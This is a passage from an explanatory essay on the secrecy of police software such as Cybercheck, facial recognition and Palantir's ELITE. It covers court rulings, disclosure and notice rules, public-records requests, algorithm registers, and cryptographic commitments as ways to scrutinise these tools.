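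An appeals court reversed two of these rulings in September 2024 without deciding whether Cybercheck worked. In *State v. Carr* (Sutton, 2024), it found that the trial judge should have considered milder measures, such as postponing the trial so the defence could subpoena the company. In *State v. Rankin* (Carr, 2024), the trial judge had tried to replicate Cybercheck's results with Google searches, and the appeals court held that judges may not conduct their own investigations.

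Ohio prosecutors must disclose relevant items that are "reasonably available" to them. In *Carr*, the court said there was an argument that this includes a company's data and software if the company acts as an instrument of the state, but it did not decide the point. If courts accepted that argument, prosecutors in cases involving other police software could no longer refuse a request just because the supplier had the records.

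Even then, the defence could not have obtained all of Cybercheck's underlying data, because the system does not keep it. Mosher testified that storing everything would take zettabytes (a zettabyte is about a trillion gigabytes). That is a good reason not to store everything, but the system could still have saved the few records that supposedly linked one person to one device. In a Texas murder case, a report relied on a wireless printer that nobody could later find, and prosecutors withdrew the report partway through the hearing.

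Officers in Aurora, Colorado, said the tool had helped in two of five cases, and an Ohio prosecutor said some of its findings matched what detectives had discovered independently. But agreement with evidence police already have is weak support for a tool, particularly if nobody counts the disagreements.

In New York, state police cited Cybercheck in their 2023 complaint against Edward Holley, whom they accused of a murder committed 20 years earlier. *News 12 uncovers ‘questionable’ AI evidence used by state police* (Gomez, 2024) reported that the special prosecutor later said she had not relied on the tool. The first trial ended without a verdict in 2025, and *Not guilty verdict* (Nandy, 2026) reported that a second jury acquitted Holley in March 2026. Jurors cited weak DNA evidence, so the acquittal was not a judgment on Cybercheck. The tool had contributed to the charge, but prosecutors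 could try the case without it.

### When a witness replaces the machine

Police can find a suspect through a face search and then leave the search out of the case file. Suppose a search for a robber returns a man's photograph. A detective shows it to the victim alongside five other photographs, and the victim picks the man. If the detective's report mentions only the victim's choice, the defence will think the case began with an eyewitness.

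A victim's identification of a suspect found by face search is weaker evidence than it seems. Face searches tend to find look-alikes, so an honest victim may pick an innocent man for the same reason the software did. The victim's identification is therefore only partly independent of the software's match.

In *Miles*, the State of New Jersey argued that its use of facial recognition was "completely removed" from the witnesses' identifications, and that the informant's tips would have led police to the witnesses anyway. Miles's sister and former girlfriend recognised him in video stills, which is much stronger evidence than a stranger choosing a face from a set. But the footage was from about 90 minutes before the shooting, and no witness identified him as the killer. The court held that details of the search might help Miles to challenge the identifications, criticise the investigation or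 argue that someone else was guilty.

Police may also skip the later checks. Guariglia (2025) argues in *Police Use of Face Recognition Continues to Wrack Up Real-World Harms*, based on a *Washington Post* investigation, that officers routinely arrest the most likely match without investigating further. In July 2025, officers arrested Angela Lipps in Tennessee for bank fraud in North Dakota, a state she had never visited, after a face search picked her out. She spent more than five months in jail before a judge dismissed the charges, although she had proof that she was in Tennessee at the time of the fraud. Vagle (2026) writes in *AI Agnotology, Cognitive Surrender, and Policing Accountability* that it is unclear how much police did to corroborate the match before obtaining the warrant.

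A notice rule would require police to disclose a facial recognition search even if prosecutors never mention it at trial. Washington State already requires agencies to tell defendants in good time before trial that they used facial recognition on them. Since most US convictions come from guilty pleas, disclosure before any plea would be better. Police should also have to tell a judge considering a warrant when a suspect's name came from software. In Lipps's case, the judge might then have asked what other evidence placed her in North Dakota.

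Notice would also help lawyers request the right records, such as the candidate list, and find out whether the witness had seen the match before making an identification. However, it would not make the supplier produce anything, and a rule that covers only defendants would not help people whom police stop and release without charge.

### Access from outside a prosecution

Journalists, campaigners and people who have never been charged can use freedom of information laws to request records. In 2026 the advocacy group Just Futures Law sued ICE and the Department of Homeland Security for records about ELITE and other Palantir tools, after requesting them under the US Freedom of Information Act. According to 404 Media's *Immigrant Rights Lawyers File Lawsuit Over Palantir’s ELITE*, the group wants contracts, training material, presentations, agreements with other agencies, and unredacted communications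 between ICE and Palantir.

The Act has exemptions that match the grounds for secrecy quite closely. They cover trade secrets, personal privacy, and law enforcement techniques whose disclosure could help people break the law. But an agency must generally release any part of a record that it can reasonably separate from the exempt parts. ICE could therefore black out a person's address in a training slide and still release the instructions for interpreting an address score.

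If the lawsuit succeeds, the public may learn which agencies supply ELITE's data and what ICE tells its staff about the scores. If agents visited someone's home, that person still could not learn why from the contracts. They would need the record of the search, and releasing it to everyone would be a serious invasion of privacy.

Public registers provide more regular but less detailed access. The Dutch government's algorithm register includes some police systems. In Britain, central government departments must publish records of certain algorithmic tools, but police forces do so voluntarily. In January 2026, the UK government announced plans for a public register of AI used by police. A useful register would at least give the software's name, purpose and supplier, and link to independent tests.

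The EU's AI Act requires registration of many high-risk systems, but it puts those for law enforcement, migration and border control in a section of the database that only the European Commission and certain national authorities can see. This protects sensitive methods but hides ordinary facts, such as which company supplies a system. Even a fully public register would describe systems, not individual cases, so a person could learn that a police force uses face matching without learning whether it had ever searched for them.

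### Checking a secret without publishing it

A judge or regulator can examine secret material in private. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, the EU's Court of Justice adopted this approach for trade secrets. The company submits the disputed information to a court or regulator, which decides how much the person seeking access may see. In police cases, the Law Enforcement Directive lets people ask a regulator to check their data if the police refuse them access. The check is independent, but the regulator sometimes tells the person little more than that it took place.

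The authorities refused a Belgian man a security clearance because he had taken part in demonstrations, and the regulator told him only that it had made the necessary checks on his data. In *Ligue des droits humains* (C-333/22, 2023), the Court of Justice held that people must be able to challenge the regulator's answer before a judge. If the file stays secret, the judge can review it, but the person still cannot see it to point out errors. Judges may also lack the technical knowledge to find those errors themselves, as the improvised tests in *Rankin* suggest.

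Independent experts can fill that gap if they agree to keep the material confidential. In 2016 a US federal judge ordered New York City's crime laboratory to let a defence expert examine the code of its DNA software. The expert found that the program sometimes discarded data without its users' knowledge. A protective order kept the code from the public until the judge lifted it in 2017, so other defendants could not easily use what the expert had learned. Such reviews are expensive, and an expert who sees only a demonstration chosen by the supplier may miss the fault.

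Joshua Kroll and colleagues (2017), in *Accountable Algorithms*, proposed a way to prove that an agency followed a fixed rule without revealing the rule. Suppose a police force has a secret scoring formula, f. Before using it, the force publishes a commitment,

c = H(f, r),

where H is a hash function and r is a random salt, as in a tamper-evident log. The force cannot later substitute another formula without breaking the match with c.

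If the formula gives a man with data x a score of 71, the force sends him a zero-knowledge proof that it knows some f and r for which H(f, r) = c and f(x) = 71. The proof reveals neither f nor r, and the man's lawyer can check it by computer. A force that had used a different formula would have almost no chance of producing a proof that passed.

The man would then know that police had not changed the formula to target him or to justify his score after he complained. The formula could still be unfair, because one that added points for visiting a mosque could pass the same test. The proof also would not show that his data were correct or that an officer had used the score properly. The force could also prove some facts about the formula, such as that changing a person's recorded ethnicity never changes the score, but somebody would first have to decide which facts matter.

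The method could also protect other people's privacy. A force could commit to a face database and prove that a suspect ranked eighth, without showing the other photographs. The calculations are demanding for large neural networks and databases, and the force has to make its commitments before the search.

The proof would have been of little use to Loomis, who did not claim that anyone had changed the COMPAS formula in his case. Cybercheck's reports are a better test of the idea, because Global Intelligence would have had to keep the data its software used in order to prove how the software reached a result.
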